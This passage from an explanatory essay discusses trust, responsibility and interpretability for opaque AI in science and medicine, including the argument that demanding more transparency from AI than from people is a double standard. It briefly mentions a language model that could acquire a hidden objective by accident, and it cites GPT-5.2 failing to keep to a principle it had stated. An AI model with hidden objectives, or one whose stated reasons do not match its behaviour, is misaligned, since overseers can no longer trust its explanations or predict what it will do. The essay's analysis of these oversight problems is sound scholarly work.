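4. So dependence on opaque AI doesn't fit the accepted account of trust in science.

Scientists could trust the people who built older instruments, just as someone crossing a bridge trusts its engineers. Koskinen agrees that Durán and Formanek describe scientists' use of AI well, but objects that they treat trust as mere reliance and leave out responsibility.

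Koskinen also considers whether a scientist and an AI system could count as a single agent, with the scientist responsible for both. Some philosophers who accept such combined agents require the human to monitor the instrument, which isn't possible if its workings are opaque. Andy Clark doesn't require constant monitoring, but on his view the scientist would be taking responsibility for something they don't understand. Koskinen concludes that philosophers have no satisfactory account of how scientists' use of AI fits with trust, but not that scientists should stop using it.

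One reply is that people can take responsibility for a system without understanding all of it. A drug company has to answer for its trials and warnings even if nobody knows how the drug works. AI developers can likewise answer for the data and objective they choose, the tests they run, and what they tell users about the system's limits. The health programme's worst fault was its developers' choice of target, which people could reasonably ask them to justify.

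This reply is weaker when training produces something that nobody chose. Koskinen points out that results can depend on value judgements, such as whether missing a disease is worse than a false alarm. Developers can measure how often a medical network makes each mistake and decide whether the balance is acceptable, but they can't defend a value judgement if they don't know the network's results depend on it. If a language model acquired a hidden objective by accident, its developers could take the blame afterwards, but they couldn't have assured anyone beforehand that the objective didn't affect its results.

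### Is there a double standard?

Nobody can trace the activity in a doctor's brain that leads to a diagnosis, and doctors themselves may not know what influenced them. Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people therefore risk holding AI to a higher standard than they hold each other to. In outline:

1. People often justifiably rely on human judgements without being able to follow the process that produced them.
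2. AI systems are not opaque in a way that matters more.
3. So it is unfair to require more transparency from AI than from people.

Schliesser suggests treating such opacity as a trade-off between the benefit of an output and the burden of watching how a person or machine produced it. On that view, nobody should demand full transparency from either. How closely to watch them would depend on the stakes and on what else could reveal a mistake.

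A common objection is that people can be questioned. *Critical Engagement* argues that transparent AI would let doctors assess a system's reasons as they would a colleague's, and so improve their own judgement. Language models can now answer questions too, but their answers may not reflect what influenced them. People's answers may not either, since people often invent reasons afterwards.

But a person who gives a reason usually comes under pressure to act consistently with it, which makes the reason more useful for predicting their behaviour. A doctor who tells colleagues that a scan is unnecessary for patients under 40 will have to explain ordering one for a 35-year-old. In the driving example, by contrast, GPT-5.2 did not keep to the principle it had stated.

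People also know a lot about the mistakes other people make. A tired radiologist may miss a small tumour, but a sticker won't make them mistake a street for a toaster. This knowledge helps hospitals decide when to ask for a second opinion. If two doctors each miss 10% of tumours and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of tumours will be missed by both. Running the same network on the same scan again will usually repeat the first mistake, and if thousands of hospitals use that network, the mistake can be repeated in all of them.

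The last difference is responsibility. A hospital can retrain or dismiss a careless doctor, and a patient can sue, but a diagnostic network can't be held responsible in these ways. People are still responsible for how they use it. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* notes that a doctor could in principle be liable even for *not* using a highly accurate AI device, if it would probably have prevented a misdiagnosis. Courts would ask whether the doctor's decisions as a whole fell below a reasonable standard.

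These differences justify treating AI differently from people, but they don't necessarily justify requiring that anyone be able to read its parameters, since we don't require that of a doctor's neurons. Tests on unusual cases would address unfamiliar mistakes more directly, and clear legal duties would address the question of who is responsible.

### Other ways to meet the same aims

Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) argues that the aims behind demands for interpretability can often be met by other means. People usually want to understand a model's workings because they want to know whether it is accurate, whether it treats groups fairly or whether it will fail in a new hospital.

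Several of the cases above support this, since researchers found the health programme's racial disparity and many of the X-ray shortcuts without reading the model. Rudin's preference for readable models in high-stakes decisions therefore needs a further argument that people can find problems more easily or more thoroughly by reading a model than by testing it.

Such an argument can be made when people don't know what to test for. Tests cover only the problems that someone has thought of, but reading a model can reveal others, as the pneumonia model's graphs did. However, interpretability research can so far explain only part of a large neural network's computation, so developers who want this advantage may have to choose a simpler model or wait for better tools.
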